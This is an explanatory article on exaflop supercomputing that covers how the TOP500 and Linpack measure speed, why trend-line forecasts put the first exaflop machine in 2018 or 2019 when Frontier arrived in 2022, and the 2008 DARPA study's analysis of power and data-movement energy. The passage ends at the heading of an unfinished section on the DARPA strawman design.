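# Exascale computing targets and the extrapolation of TOP500 supercomputer performance

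## What an exaflop is and how the TOP500 measures it

An exaflop computer performs at least 10^18 floating-point operations per second. Around 2008, trend lines fitted to the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, pointed to the first such machine in about 2018 or 2019, and US agencies wanted it to draw no more than 20 megawatts. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exaflop machine on the list in 2022 and drew slightly more than 20 megawatts. The accuracy of the forecasts depends partly on how an exaflop is defined and which trend line is used.

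### Operations and precision

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and significant digits called the fraction. Flop/s means floating-point operations per second. Each prefix is a thousand times larger than the one before: giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18), zetta (10^21).

The operations differ in precision, because a computer can store a number in more or fewer bits. The 64-bit format, also called FP64 or double precision, has 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the fraction, which gives about 16 decimal digits. The common 16-bit format has 10 bits for the fraction, or about three digits, and the 8-bit formats have two or three bits. Neural networks can work with the shorter formats, which chips process much faster. *High-Performance Computing and Responsibly Reckless Algorithms*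 (Dongarra, 2025) lists Nvidia's H100 chip at a peak of 67 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 990 in 16-bit and 1,980 in 8-bit. At those rates, an exaflop takes about 500 chips in 8-bit arithmetic and about 15,000 in 64-bit.

Scientific simulation mostly needs 64-bit, or double-precision, arithmetic. Bronson Messer, director of science at Oak Ridge's computing facility, told the facility's news service, OLCF (2021), that double-precision speed is the key to how useful a supercomputer is for science, though not every operation in a code needs it. The TOP500 ranks machines only by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

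### The Linpack benchmark

TOP500 ranks machines by one test, High-Performance Linpack (HPL). The benchmark gives the machine a dense system of n linear equations, Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n table of numbers with few or no zeros, and times how long it takes to find x. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require LU factorization with partial pivoting. The machine splits A into a lower and an upper triangular matrix, reordering rows to keep rounding errors small, and then solves the two triangular systems, which is easy. This takes (2/3)n³ operations plus smaller terms of order n². The score is the operation count from this formula, rather than a measured count, divided by the elapsed time. With 20 million equations the count is about 5.3 × 10^21, so a machine running at exactly one exaflop/s would need about an hour and a half, and the matrix alone would fill 3.2 petabytes of memory.

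*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains why the list uses Linpack. By the early 1990s, small vector machines and massively parallel ones had joined the large vector machines on the market, and counting "supercomputers" no longer meant much. The list's editors wanted measured speeds because vendors' estimates were often outlandish and sometimes described systems that did not exist. Linpack had by far the most published results. Its main rival, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, was closer to real applications but had enough results to rank at most 40 percent of the systems.

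The TOP500's Linpack score is intended as a reasonable upper bound on the speed of scientific applications, not as a stand-in for them. As a check, Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's No. 1 system with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding application performance. From 1993 to 2014, the winning application ran on average at half the Linpack speed of the No. 1 machine, and the two series had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two series that grow a thousandfold in a decade or so will correlate closely. The prize also goes to exceptional codes, so the ratio of one half is a poor guide to ordinary ones. Jack Dongarra, who introduced Linpack and co-wrote the article reporting this comparison, says in his 2025 slides that Linpack scores no longer correlate strongly with application performance.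 His reason is that arithmetic capacity was scarce when the benchmark began in 1979, whereas machines now have more of it than they can use.

The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the speed it achieved on HPL, and Rpeak is its theoretical maximum, with every arithmetic unit busy on every clock cycle. The ratio of Rmax to Rpeak varies considerably. In June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), it was 51 percent for Aurora in Illinois, 64 percent for El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and 80 percent for China's LineShine, the new No. 1. A forecast of "an exaflop" should therefore specify Rmax or Rpeak. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), by a group of scientists who advise the US government, assessed the feasibility of an exaflop of *peak* performance. A machine with Aurora's ratio could meet that standard and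 score only about half an exaflop on HPL.

### Three series, three kinds of trend

Forecasters extrapolate three series from the list: the speed of the No. 1 system, the speed of the No. 500 system, and the sum of all 500 speeds. (The average is the sum divided by 500, so it grows at the same rate.) The three series can grow at quite different rates over the same period. Between June and November 2026, the No. 1 speed did not change. The sum rose 4.4 percent to 19.57 exaflop/s and the No. 500 speed rose 7.3 percent to 2.857 petaflop/s, according to 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha.

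The performance of the No. 1 system rises in steps. One laboratory's purchase sets the value, which then stays flat until someone installs a faster machine. A budget delay or a late chip can shift a step by years.

The No. 500 series is much smoother because it depends on the whole market. Each new system that enters the list pushes an old one off the bottom, so the threshold rises gradually as long as buyers keep buying, and its rise depends on how many new systems enter. Strohmaier and colleagues counted about 190 new systems on each list until about 2012. TOP500 (2026) reported only 27 on the November 2026 list, the fewest ever.

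The TOP500 sum looks smooth on a chart but depends heavily on the fastest machines. In November 2026 the top ten supplied half of it. When the sum rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s in June 2026, two machines new to the list accounted for about three quarters of the gain: LineShine and HPC7, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni.

A forecast of the first exaflop machine is a forecast of the No. 1 series, the most erratic of the three. The No. 500 series has a steadier slope, but applying that slope to No. 1 assumes that the ratio of their speeds stays constant. That ratio rose from about 140 in June 1993 to about 770 in November 2026.

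All three series also leave out machines whose owners do not submit results. Dongarra noted in 2025 that China had stopped submitting and was rumored to have three or four exascale systems. Leaving out a very fast machine affects the No. 1 series most, the sum somewhat, and the No. 500 series hardly at all.

### One machine, three scores

Two newer benchmarks show how much an exaflop rating depends on the choice of HPL. One of them, High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), also solves Ax = b, but with a sparse matrix, in which nearly every entry is zero. Three-dimensional physics simulations produce such matrices because each point in space interacts directly only with its neighbors. The machine starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Each step fetches the matrix from memory and does very little arithmetic with each number, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting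 for data.

In HPL-MxP, the machine stores the matrix in low precision, typically 16 bits, and factorizes it at that precision. It then uses 64-bit arithmetic to compute how far the approximate solution is from satisfying the equations, solves for a correction, and repeats until the answer has 64-bit accuracy. The corrections take only on the order of n² operations, so nearly all the work is in the factorization and runs at low-precision speed. The score still uses the HPL formula, (2/3)n³ divided by the time.

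In June 2026 El Capitan scored 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL, 17.41 petaflop/s on HPCG and 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP. Its HPCG score is just under 1 percent of its HPL score, and its HPL-MxP score is about nine times its HPL score, so the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of almost a thousand. No machine has reached an exaflop on HPCG, and the HPCG leader, LineShine, would have to be 45 times as fast to do so.

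The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Japan's Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's speed on HPL but nearly matches it on HPCG, with 16.00 petaflop/s. LineShine has no accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the bulk of the arithmetic alongside a general-purpose processor. It leads on HPL and HPCG but comes fourth on HPL-MxP.

HPCG is probably a better guide than HPL to most simulation work, but it is of little use for long extrapolations. The first HPCG list, in 2014, had 15 entries, and the November 2025 list had 129, about a quarter of the TOP500 (HPCG, 2025). Forecasters use HPL mainly because it has results for 500 machines twice a year since 1993.

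### Emulated 64-bit arithmetic

Because low-precision hardware is much faster, researchers have looked for ways to get 64-bit results from it. Most of HPL's work is matrix multiplication, which the Ozaki scheme can do on 8-bit units. The first version of the scheme cuts each number into seven or eight short slices, multiplies the slices of one matrix by those of the other, and adds up the partial products with the right scaling. This can take several dozen low-precision multiplications for one 64-bit product. A second version scales the entries to integers and works with their remainders after division by 15 or 16 different numbers. It needs only one multiplication per divisor, and then uses the Chinese remainder theorem to recover the full answer.

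Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* that emulation gives a theoretical speedup of seven for 64-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200. The chip's 8-bit integer units are about 112 times as fast as its 64-bit ones, but each emulated multiplication takes sixteen 8-bit multiplications. For its newer Rubin chip, Nvidia reports 33 teraflop/s of native 64-bit speed and 200 teraflop/s for emulated matrix multiplication.

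The TOP500 does not accept such results. Its rules exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic", along with Strassen's method (a shortcut that multiplies matrices in fewer operations) and the low-precision-then-refine approach of HPL-MxP. The call for submissions explains that this keeps the numbers comparable across all computers (TOP500, 2026). The ban on emulation mentions only integer arithmetic, so it may not cover the method in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025), which emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication on 8-bit floating-point units. However, the rules also require (2/3)n³ double-precision operations, which on a natural reading excludes that method too.

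The ban has a numerical justification as well as a bookkeeping one. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied pairs of matrices after rescaling them by random powers of two that left the exact product unchanged. Native 64-bit results stayed the same, but emulated results lost accuracy as the spread of magnitudes grew and eventually became badly wrong. The team works for AMD, Nvidia's competitor, but AMD's own MI455X has only 5 teraflop/s of native 64-bit speed, so the criticism also applies to AMD. Dongarra reports the same weakness in emulation from a separate error analysis.

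The supercomputing researcher Satoshi Matsuoka has argued that 8-bit emulation can replace native 64-bit hardware across scientific computing. The AMD team replies that the Ozaki scheme speeds up only large dense matrix multiplication, which dominates less than 10 percent of the field. HPL is in that fraction, so allowing emulation would raise HPL scores far more than it would speed up most science. Excluding emulation distorts the trend in the other direction, because a huge machine built from chips with little native 64-bit speed would look slow on the list. Nvidia's B300, for example, has only 1.3 teraflop/s of native 64-bit speed, compared with 40 for the B200.

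### From megawatts to picojoules

A power limit on an exaflop machine also limits the energy each operation can use. Twenty megawatts is 2 × 10^7 joules per second. Dividing by 10^18 operations per second gives 2 × 10^-11 joules, or 20 picojoules, per operation. At exascale, each picojoule per operation adds one megawatt. The same limit, expressed as efficiency, is 50 gigaflops per watt.

The power budget has to cover moving data as well as arithmetic, and moving data is the harder part. JASON estimated that fetching one 64-bit number from memory for every operation would take 1.3 gigawatts with 2013 hardware, or 1,300 picojoules per fetch, and expected this to fall to 320 megawatts by 2020. HPL avoids most of this energy use because it performs about n³ operations on only n² numbers, so it can reuse each number many times. An exaflop in 20 megawatts was therefore a plausible goal for HPL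 well before it was plausible for codes that resemble HPCG.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Two trends in chipmaking drove the growth that forecasters extrapolated. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months, or grows by a factor of 1.59 per year. Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, was the rule that smaller transistors need less voltage. As long as it held, each generation of chips could hold more transistors and run them faster without using more power.

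Dennard scaling failed around 2004 to 2006, when designers could no longer lower voltage in proportion to transistor size. Transistor counts kept rising, but clock speeds stalled, and LineShine's processors run at only 1.55 gigahertz. Since then, designers have had to gain speed mainly by running more arithmetic units in parallel, all of which draw power. JASON expected an exaflop machine to need a billion simultaneous threads of computation. The slope of a trend line fitted in 2008 to the TOP500 list's first fifteen years came mostly from the period when Dennard scaling still worked.

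## Extrapolations from the TOP500 trend lines

The 2018 and 2019 dates for an exaflop came from arithmetic that anyone can redo with a few entries from the list. If performance starts at P₀ and grows by the same factor g every year, it reaches P = P₀ × g^t after t years. Then log P = log P₀ + t log g, which is a straight line in t with slope log g. A forecaster plots the logarithm of each list's speed against its date and fits a line, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The slope gives g, and extending the line gives the forecast. Growing by a factor F takes ln F / ln g years.

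### Two routes to 2019

The simplest extrapolation uses only two machines. Intel's ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, led the list in June 1997 with 1.068 teraflop/s. IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, led it in June 2008 with 1.026 petaflop/s. Both figures come from *The TOP500 Project* (Meuer, 2008), a set of slides by the list's co-founder Hans Meuer. The top machine's performance grew by a factor of 961 in 11 years, or 1.87 per year. If it grew roughly a thousandfold again over the next 11 years, it would reach an exaflop/s in June 2019.

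The longer calculation uses the growth factor from all the lists, which Strohmaier and colleagues put at 1.91 per year until 2008. Since ln 1000 is 6.908 and ln 1.91 is 0.647, a thousandfold increase takes 10.7 years. Counted from Roadrunner, that gives a date of early 2019. The agreement between the two results is a weak cross-check, because both calculations use the same fifteen years of data.

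### The published forecasts

Meuer had been publicly extrapolating these trend lines since 1997. At that year's International Supercomputing Conference, he predicted that every machine on the list would reach a teraflop by 2005, when only ASCI Red had done so. HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008) recounts that he was nervous about forecasting eight years ahead but turned out to be right. Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), in *Supercomputing*, repeated the forecast and also predicted a petaflop machine toward the end of the decade. By early 2008, Meuer had extended the lines to an exaflop.

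| Forecast made | Event | Forecast date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | All 500 systems at a teraflop or more | 2005 | June 2005 |
| 2003 | First petaflop system | Toward 2010 | June 2008 |
| Early 2008 | First petaflop system | November 2008 | June 2008 |
| Early 2008 | All 500 systems at a petaflop or more | June 2016 | June 2019 |
| Early 2008 | First exaflop system | November 2018 | June 2022 |
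| October 2008 | First exaflop system | 2019 | June 2022 |

The forecasts for events up to 2008 were right or slightly pessimistic, and the later ones were about three years too early. The later ones include the forecast for the No. 500 system, which did not pass a petaflop/s until June 2019, when it reached 1.022 petaflop/s, according to VentureBeat's *Top500*. The No. 500 series is the smoothest of the three, so the irregular timing of record machines cannot fully explain the errors. Growth had also slowed across the list. Meuer's success in 1997 was evidence for the method, but only for years when growth kept its old pace.

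The dates given in early 2008 for a petaflop and an exaflop are exactly ten years apart, which implies an annual growth factor of about 2.0, higher than the 1.91 that Strohmaier and colleagues later reported for the same period. By October, with Roadrunner on the list, Meuer showed a chart that ran from ASCI Red through Roadrunner to an exaflop machine in "2019 ??", which he named Wile E. Coyote, also with question marks.

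Horst Simon, another of the list's editors, was still using the trend in April 2010, when his *Future Trends in Computing* (Simon 2010) gave a growth factor of 1.86 and reproduced a chart by IBM's David Turek titled "Extrapolating to Exaflop/s in 2018". He did not treat the extrapolation as guaranteed, and a few slides earlier he had captioned a chart from the 2008 DARPA study "We won't reach Exaflops with this approach".

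Simon also extrapolated power. Computations per kilowatt-hour were improving by a factor of about 1.5 per year, so annual performance growth of 1.86 implied that the power of a leading system would grow by a factor of 1.86 / 1.5, or 1.24, per year. He did not extend this to an exaflop. Jaguar, the No. 1 system at the time, ran at 1.759 petaflop/s and drew 6.95 megawatts. Applying Simon's factors to Jaguar gives an exaflop in early 2020 at about 63 megawatts. Applying them to the more efficient Roadrunner, which drew 2.35 megawatts, gives an exaflop in mid-2019 at about 25 megawatts. The starting machine hardly affects the date, but it changes the power by a factor of 2.5. The trend lines therefore never firmly supported the figure of 20 megawatts, which appears in Simon's slides in a table of targets for 2018.

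### Projecting the parts of a machine

A trend line through total performance ignores how the machine is built. *Using the TOP500 to Trace and Project Technology and Architecture Trends* (Kogge and Dysart, 2011) instead used the list to update the DARPA study's projections of performance, parallelism, memory and power. That study, led by Peter Kogge, had separated the effects of better chips from the effects of machine design and projected two classes of machine. "Heavyweight" systems used high-end commodity microprocessors, and "lightweight" ones, mainly IBM's Blue Gene, used many simple, slow, low-power processors. The 2011 paper added a "heterogeneous" class built around GPU-like chips, which later updates call hybrid.

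In *Yearly Update*, a report for Sandia, Kogge and Resnick (2013) set out the assumptions year by year. In the heavyweight model, a processor core always needs 341 million transistors and a chip always measures 220 square millimeters, so the number of cores per chip rises only as transistors shrink, from 2 in 2004 to 38 in 2013 and 121 in 2018. From 2013 on, each core performs at most 8 operations per clock cycle. Other assumptions set the number of processors on a board, boards in a rack and racks in a machine.

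Multiplying the 2018 values (121 cores, 8 operations, 16 processors, 32 boards, 600 racks) gives about 300 million operations per clock cycle. The largest heavyweight machine allowed would therefore have needed a clock of about 3.4 gigahertz to reach a peak of one exaflop, at a time when such chips ran at 2 to 3 gigahertz. In the model, each rack could draw up to 258 kilowatts, for a total of 155 megawatts. Kogge and Resnick warned that such combinations were probably infeasible and served only to bound the possibilities.

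Two assumptions about memory and communication power produced a range of projections. The "scaled" version assumes that the power of each memory chip and of the routers stays constant as the processors get faster, which the report calls clearly optimistic. The "constant" version assumes that memory and router power rise in proportion to peak speed, as if the energy needed to move a bit never fell, which is probably too pessimistic.

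Kogge and Resnick then compared the projections with the machines that had appeared through 2012. Heavyweight systems were between the two versions of their projection until 2010 and close to the scaled version afterward. Hybrid systems followed their projection reasonably well. Lightweight systems were below theirs, mainly because laboratories had bought fewer racks than the model assumed. Energy per operation, which does not depend on the number of racks, was within the projected range for all the new machines.

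The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because four years is a short test and the ranges were wide. Still, the model made its errors easier to diagnose by separating a shortfall in racks, which is a matter of budgets, from a shortfall in energy per operation, which would have been a matter of engineering. A trend line through total performance cannot show that difference.

In *Reading the Tea-Leaves*, Kogge (2014) compared the model's projections for different designs with the goal of 20 picojoules per operation, measured at peak speed. He concluded that heavyweight machines would never reach the goal, lightweight machines would come close, and hybrids might reach it. Frontier, which combines general-purpose processors with GPUs, is a hybrid.

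### Three years late or seven times too slow

Frontier came three years after a forecast date of mid-2019 and about three and a half years after the November 2018 date that Meuer forecast. That looks respectable for a forecast made more than ten years ahead in a field where vendors and technologies come and go.

The forecast looks much worse when judged by performance level. In June 2019 the No. 1 system was Summit, at Oak Ridge, with 148.6 petaflop/s, as Getov (2020) reports in *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?*. The trend line's forecast for the No. 1 system was 6.7 times as high, which was almost two thirds of the combined 1.56 exaflop/s of all 500 systems on the list (TOP500, 2019).

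Lateness and shortfall in speed both measure the gap between the actual machine and the trend line. On a logarithmic chart, lateness is the horizontal distance and the shortfall is the vertical distance. If the line has an annual growth factor of g, a delay of d years corresponds to a shortfall by a factor of g^d. With g at 1.87, delays of one, two and three years correspond to factors of 1.87, 3.5 and 6.5. A modest error in time therefore becomes a large error in performance, and the effect increases with the growth rate.

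Whether a forecast's error in date or in speed matters more depends on who used it. A laboratory that could postpone a project needed to know when the machine would arrive. A climate group that had planned a simulation for 2019 on an exaflop machine had about 15 percent of the speed it expected.

The table extends the comparison to other years, using a line that passes through one petaflop in June 2008 and one exaflop in June 2019. Most of the speeds from 2016 on come from *Fastest supercomputer by year*, a compilation of TOP500 results.

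| List | No. 1 system | Speed (petaflop/s) | Trend line (petaflop/s) | Speed relative to line | Position in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Jaguar | 1.76 | 2.4 | 1.4 times too slow | 0.5 years behind |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 23 | 1.5 times faster | 0.6 years ahead |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 | 152 | 1.6 times too slow | 0.8 years behind |
| June 2018 | Summit | 122 | 534 | 4.4 times too slow | 2.3 years behind |
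| June 2019 | Summit | 149 | 1,000 | 6.7 times too slow | 3.0 years behind |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 442 | 2,430 | 5.5 times too slow | 2.7 years behind |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1,102 | 6,580 | 6.0 times too slow | 2.8 years behind |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | 1,742 | 30,000 | 17 times too slow | 4.5 years behind |
| November 2026 | LineShine | about 2,200 | 105,000 | 48 times too slow | 6.2 years behind |

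The forecast still seemed to be accurate in 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 was ahead of it. In June 2016, the next Chinese system to lead the list was less than a year behind. The No. 1 systems alone showed little sign of a problem until about 2018. In June of that year, when Summit took first place, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) included "slow-down, aging, and concentration" among its topics.

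Between Summit's 2019 result and Frontier, the top speed grew by a factor of 7.4 in three years, or 1.95 per year, slightly faster than the old trend, so the delay stayed near three years. The forecast looks more accurate if judged when Frontier arrived than if judged now, because the top speed has only doubled since then and the delay has more than doubled.

A large shortfall in speed can also make a forecast too pessimistic. In February 2020 Getov expected an exaflop on HPL "soon", but he considered it unrealistic that this would require only a sevenfold gain over Summit's speed and a fivefold gain in energy efficiency. He thought tenfold gains in both were more realistic. Frontier reached an exaflop 28 months later with 7.4 times Summit's speed.

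### What a fitted line leaves out

A line fitted to TOP500 performance shows how fast performance grew but not why, and total growth can stay steady while the underlying hardware changes completely. Kogge and Resnick averaged the ten fastest machines of each year and found that their HPL speed grew by a factor of about 1.8 per year both before and after 2004. Yet after 2004 clock speeds had stopped rising, cores per processor had begun to grow by a factor of about 1.3 per year, and memory per core had stopped growing or was shrinking. An engineer who knew that Dennard scaling had failed therefore had a reason to doubt the next decade's growth that was not visible in the trend line.

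A growth rate fitted over a long period is also slow to reflect a change. In 2014 Kogge titled a chart "Unbroken Growth in TOP500 Rmax", with a growth factor of 1.88, and concluded that the TOP500 was still growing about twofold a year. Strohmaier and colleagues reported in 2015 that the speed of the No. 500 system had grown by a factor of only 1.55 per year since 2008. The two results are compatible because Kogge was looking at the top of the list, where a few very large purchases had kept growth high, and because the two analyses covered different periods. A single line fitted through twenty years averages the old and new rates, so it obscures the slowdown that a separate fit from 2008 shows.

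Fitting the trend to a different period, or fitting window, can change the projected exascale date by years. The table applies several published growth factors to the same starting point, Roadrunner in June 2008.

| Source of the growth factor | Factor per year | Date of an exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| List editors' 1999 analysis | 1.82 | Late 2019 |
| Simon, 2010 | 1.86 | Mid-2019 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues, lists to 2008 | 1.91 | Early 2019 |
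| Fastest computers over six decades | 1.58 | Mid-2023 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues, No. 500 after 2008 | 1.55 | Early 2024 |

*Five Trends*, a later set of slides, quotes the 1.82 from a 1999 paper by the list's editors. All the windows that begin in 1993 and end by 2010 give 2019, which may have made the date seem more certain than it was. The six-decade rate comes from *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (2005), in which Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues found that the peak speed of the leading computers had risen about a hundredfold per decade since the 1950s. Extrapolating from Roadrunner at that rate gives a date only about a year away from Frontier's.

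This shows that a defensible alternative was available before 2008, and that the choice between 2019 and 2023 depended on whether the faster growth since 1993 would last. It does not prove that longer windows are better. In 2008 the six-decade rate would have seemed too low, because performance on the list had grown faster than that for fifteen years, and the rate's success is partly due to luck in where the next machines fell.

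An extrapolation from only two milestones is sensitive to small disagreements about their dates. JASON dated the teraflop to 1997 and the petaflop, by peak speed, to 2007, and asked whether the trend could provide another thousandfold increase in about 2017. Using the 2008 Linpack result for the petaflop instead moves the exaflop from 2017 to 2019, because the extrapolation starts a year later and the interval is a year longer.

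Individual record machines can distort an extrapolation more. In November 2001 the No. 1 system was ASCI White, with 7.226 teraflop/s. A line from the first No. 1 system (59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993) through ASCI White reaches an exaflop in the second half of 2022, almost exactly when Frontier appeared. In June 2002 the Earth Simulator, bought by the Japanese government, took first place with 35.86 teraflop/s, five times as fast as ASCI White. A line drawn through the Earth Simulator instead reaches an exaflop in late 2016, almost six years earlier.

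A least-squares fit to every list would have moved less, because the earlier points constrain the line. But the record holder stays at the top for several lists, and the fit counts each repetition as a new observation. The Earth Simulator, for example, was still No. 1 in November 2003. A fit to 30 lists therefore rests on far fewer than 30 independent measurements, and the scatter of the points around the line understates the uncertainty of extending it. Meuer's question marks reflected that uncertainty better than a date as precise as "November 2018".

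The trend line is still useful as a compact summary of past growth and as a baseline for detecting a slowdown. Extrapolating it has also worked over a few years, while the mix of technology and spending stays roughly the same. An eleven-year extrapolation needs a further argument, based on chips, power and budgets, that whatever drove the growth will continue.

### The same exercise for a zettaflop

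Forecasters have since moved on to the next thousandfold increase, to a zettaflop. In 2018 Liao and co-authors in China expected a zettaflop machine in about 2035. In 2021 Intel gave a date of 2027. AMD estimated in 2023 that such a machine would need nearly 500 megawatts.

Intel's date is now out of reach as measured by 64-bit HPL. The No. 1 system in November 2026 runs at about 2.2 exaflop/s, so reaching a zettaflop in 2027 would take a roughly 450-fold increase in about a year. Liao's date is still possible, but the top speed would have to double every year for nine years, slightly faster than it grew before 2008.

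When extrapolating from the present, the projected date for a zettaflop machine depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At the old factor of 1.87 per year, it arrives in 2036. At the rate since Frontier, about 1.19 per year, it arrives in the early 2060s. The lower rate is based on four years and three record machines, so it is no more reliable than the line through the Earth Simulator. The higher rate assumes a recovery in growth that has not begun.

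AMD's estimate is harder to assess because it concerns power. Its figure of 500 megawatts for a zettaflop machine equals 0.5 picojoules per operation, or 2,000 gigaflops per watt. The power is 25 times the limit once set for an exaflop machine, and the efficiency is 40 times what that limit required.

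## The 2008 DARPA engineering study

In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked what technology an exaflop machine would need and whether that technology could be ready by 2015. Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led a panel of 22 people who studied the question during the second half of the year. They projected two existing kinds of supercomputer forward to 2015, then designed a third from scratch and added up the power its parts would use. Even the new design needed about 68 megawatts to reach an exaflop, while the limit was 20 megawatts. The panel concluded that an exaflop machine could not be built within DARPA's limits by 2015.

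The 2018 date for reaching an exaflop at 20 megawatts comes from later plans, not from the 2008 study. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* reports on a December 2009 workshop about building exascale computers by 2018, and *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* combines that date with the 20-megawatt limit.

### What DARPA asked

The panel's report, *ExaScale Computing Study: Technology Challenges in Achieving Exascale Systems*, appeared in September 2008. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprinted it in full along with three follow-up studies. The panel had to determine whether mainstream technology would allow a thousandfold increase in computing capability by 2015 and, if not, identify the obstacles and the research most likely to remove them.

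DARPA wanted the increase in machines of three sizes. The largest would fill a building and run a thousand times as fast as the petaflop systems then on order. The middle one would fit a petaflop into one or two racks, and the smallest would fit a teraflop into a few chips for use in vehicles and aircraft.

The 20-megawatt limit applied to the building-size machine and covered only its computing equipment. DARPA started from the space and power that a petaflop machine of 2010 would need. Because a thousandfold gain in the same footprint looked so difficult, the panel could assume roughly twice that space and power, up to 500 racks and 20 megawatts.

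The panel called 2015 "an aggressive goal". It allowed about half the time that reaching a petaflop had taken, counted from the first petaflop workshop in 1994. To meet the 2015 date, the technology had to be ready for product design by 2013 or 2014, and industry had to see its value by 2010. The panel therefore treated the date and the power limit as conditions to test rather than projections from a trend. It also mostly ignored cost, so its findings concern what engineers could build and have little bearing on what a laboratory could afford.

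The members came from Intel, IBM, Cray, Micron and Hewlett-Packard, as well as universities and government. Kogge (2011) recalled in *The Tops in Flops*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that many of them had worked on the petaflop machines of the day and expected the next step to be hard, but that the results still surprised them.

### Extending the machines of 2007

IBM's Blue Gene/P, one of the most efficient designs available at the time, needed 2.9 megawatts per petaflop/s, so an exaflop/s machine with the same efficiency would have needed 2.9 gigawatts. Slides from Louisiana State University, where panel member Thomas Sterling worked, gave an estimate of about 5 gigawatts, more than 100,000 racks and $25 billion for a machine built from existing parts. To reach 20 megawatts, engineers had to improve on Blue Gene/P's efficiency by a factor of about 145 in eight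 years.

The panel first asked how much existing machines would improve through normal evolution. Its heavyweight projection started from the Red Storm and Cray XT line, which used the fastest commodity microprocessors. It scaled cores, boards and racks by much the same rules as Kogge and Resnick's 2013 update, and memory in proportion to peak speed, at about 0.3 bytes per flop/s.

The panel bounded the result with two power models that the update also used. In the optimistic model, memory and router power stays constant, while in the pessimistic model it rises with peak speed.

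| Heavyweight projection | Efficiency (gigaflops per watt) | Shortfall from 50 gigaflops per watt | Peak speed with 600 racks (petaflop/s) | Power allowed for 600 racks (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, optimistic | 1.0 | 50 times | 68 | 77 |
| 2015, pessimistic | 0.06 | about 800 times | 4.9 | 77 |
| 2020, optimistic | 2.25 | 22 times | 160 | 155 |
| 2020, pessimistic | 0.06 | about 800 times | 9.2 | 155 |

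At 20 megawatts, a heavyweight machine of 2015 would have reached between about 1 and 20 petaflop/s. The panel said that narrowing this wide range would take much more detailed work, but even the upper end was far short of the exaflop/s (1,000 petaflop/s) that DARPA had asked about.

The lightweight projection, based on Blue Gene, came closer, reaching an exaflop some time after 2020 if power was no constraint. In 2015 its efficiency would still be between 10 and 100 times too low. The panel built the projection on data from Blue Gene/L, and the first projected values agreed well with what was known about the newer Blue Gene/P. That agreement covers only one generation, so it is little evidence that the projection would hold for the third or fourth.

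Efficiency roughly followed its historical trend in the optimistic heavyweight model but leveled off in the pessimistic one, because moving data took most of the power and the energy needed to move each bit never fell. Anyone who extended the efficiency trend to 2015 was implicitly assuming that this energy would keep falling as fast as performance rose.

In *Exascale Computing*, a talk on the study, Kogge (2009) said evolutionary progress would reach exascale "at best 2020ish", and then with limited memory. His chart of the projections included the warning "But not at 20 MW!" His estimated date was later than the TOP500 extrapolations and closer to Frontier's arrival in 2022.

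### The energy cost of moving data

Arithmetic looked like the easier part of the power problem. According to Kogge, the circuitry for one operation used about 70 picojoules at the time of the study, and engineers could expect to cut that to between 5 and 10 picojoules over the next decade. The power limit allowed 20 picojoules per operation, so the arithmetic alone would fit within it.

However, an operation typically takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, and those nearly 200 bits have to travel to and from some kind of memory, often several times. With this traffic included, Kogge put the best realistic figure for a conventional exaflop design in 2015 at 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, or 1 to 10 gigawatts for the machine. The heavyweight projections give a similar range, since 1.0 and 0.06 gigaflops per watt equal 1,000 and about 17,000 picojoules per operation.

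The energy needed to read data depends mainly on how far the data has to travel. In *Hardware Evolution Trends of Extreme Scale Computing*, a Caltech lecture, Kogge (2011) calculated this energy at each distance in the panel's clean-sheet design, which was far more energy-efficient than a conventional machine.

| Location of the data | Energy per read (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Nearest cache (L1) | 39 |
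| Elsewhere on the same chip | 385 |
| Memory chips attached to the processor | 1,380 |
| Memory attached to another processor | 13,819 |

An arithmetic operation in the same design takes about 10 picojoules, so one read from another processor's memory takes well over a thousand times as much energy. The request crosses the processor chip, passes through several routers, and crosses a second processor chip to reach the right memory chip. The data then returns along the same path. Optical links between racks account for about half the energy of the read, and routing for about a quarter. Reading the memory cells takes only about 1 percent, so a more efficient memory chip alone would barely reduce the total.

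### The strawman design

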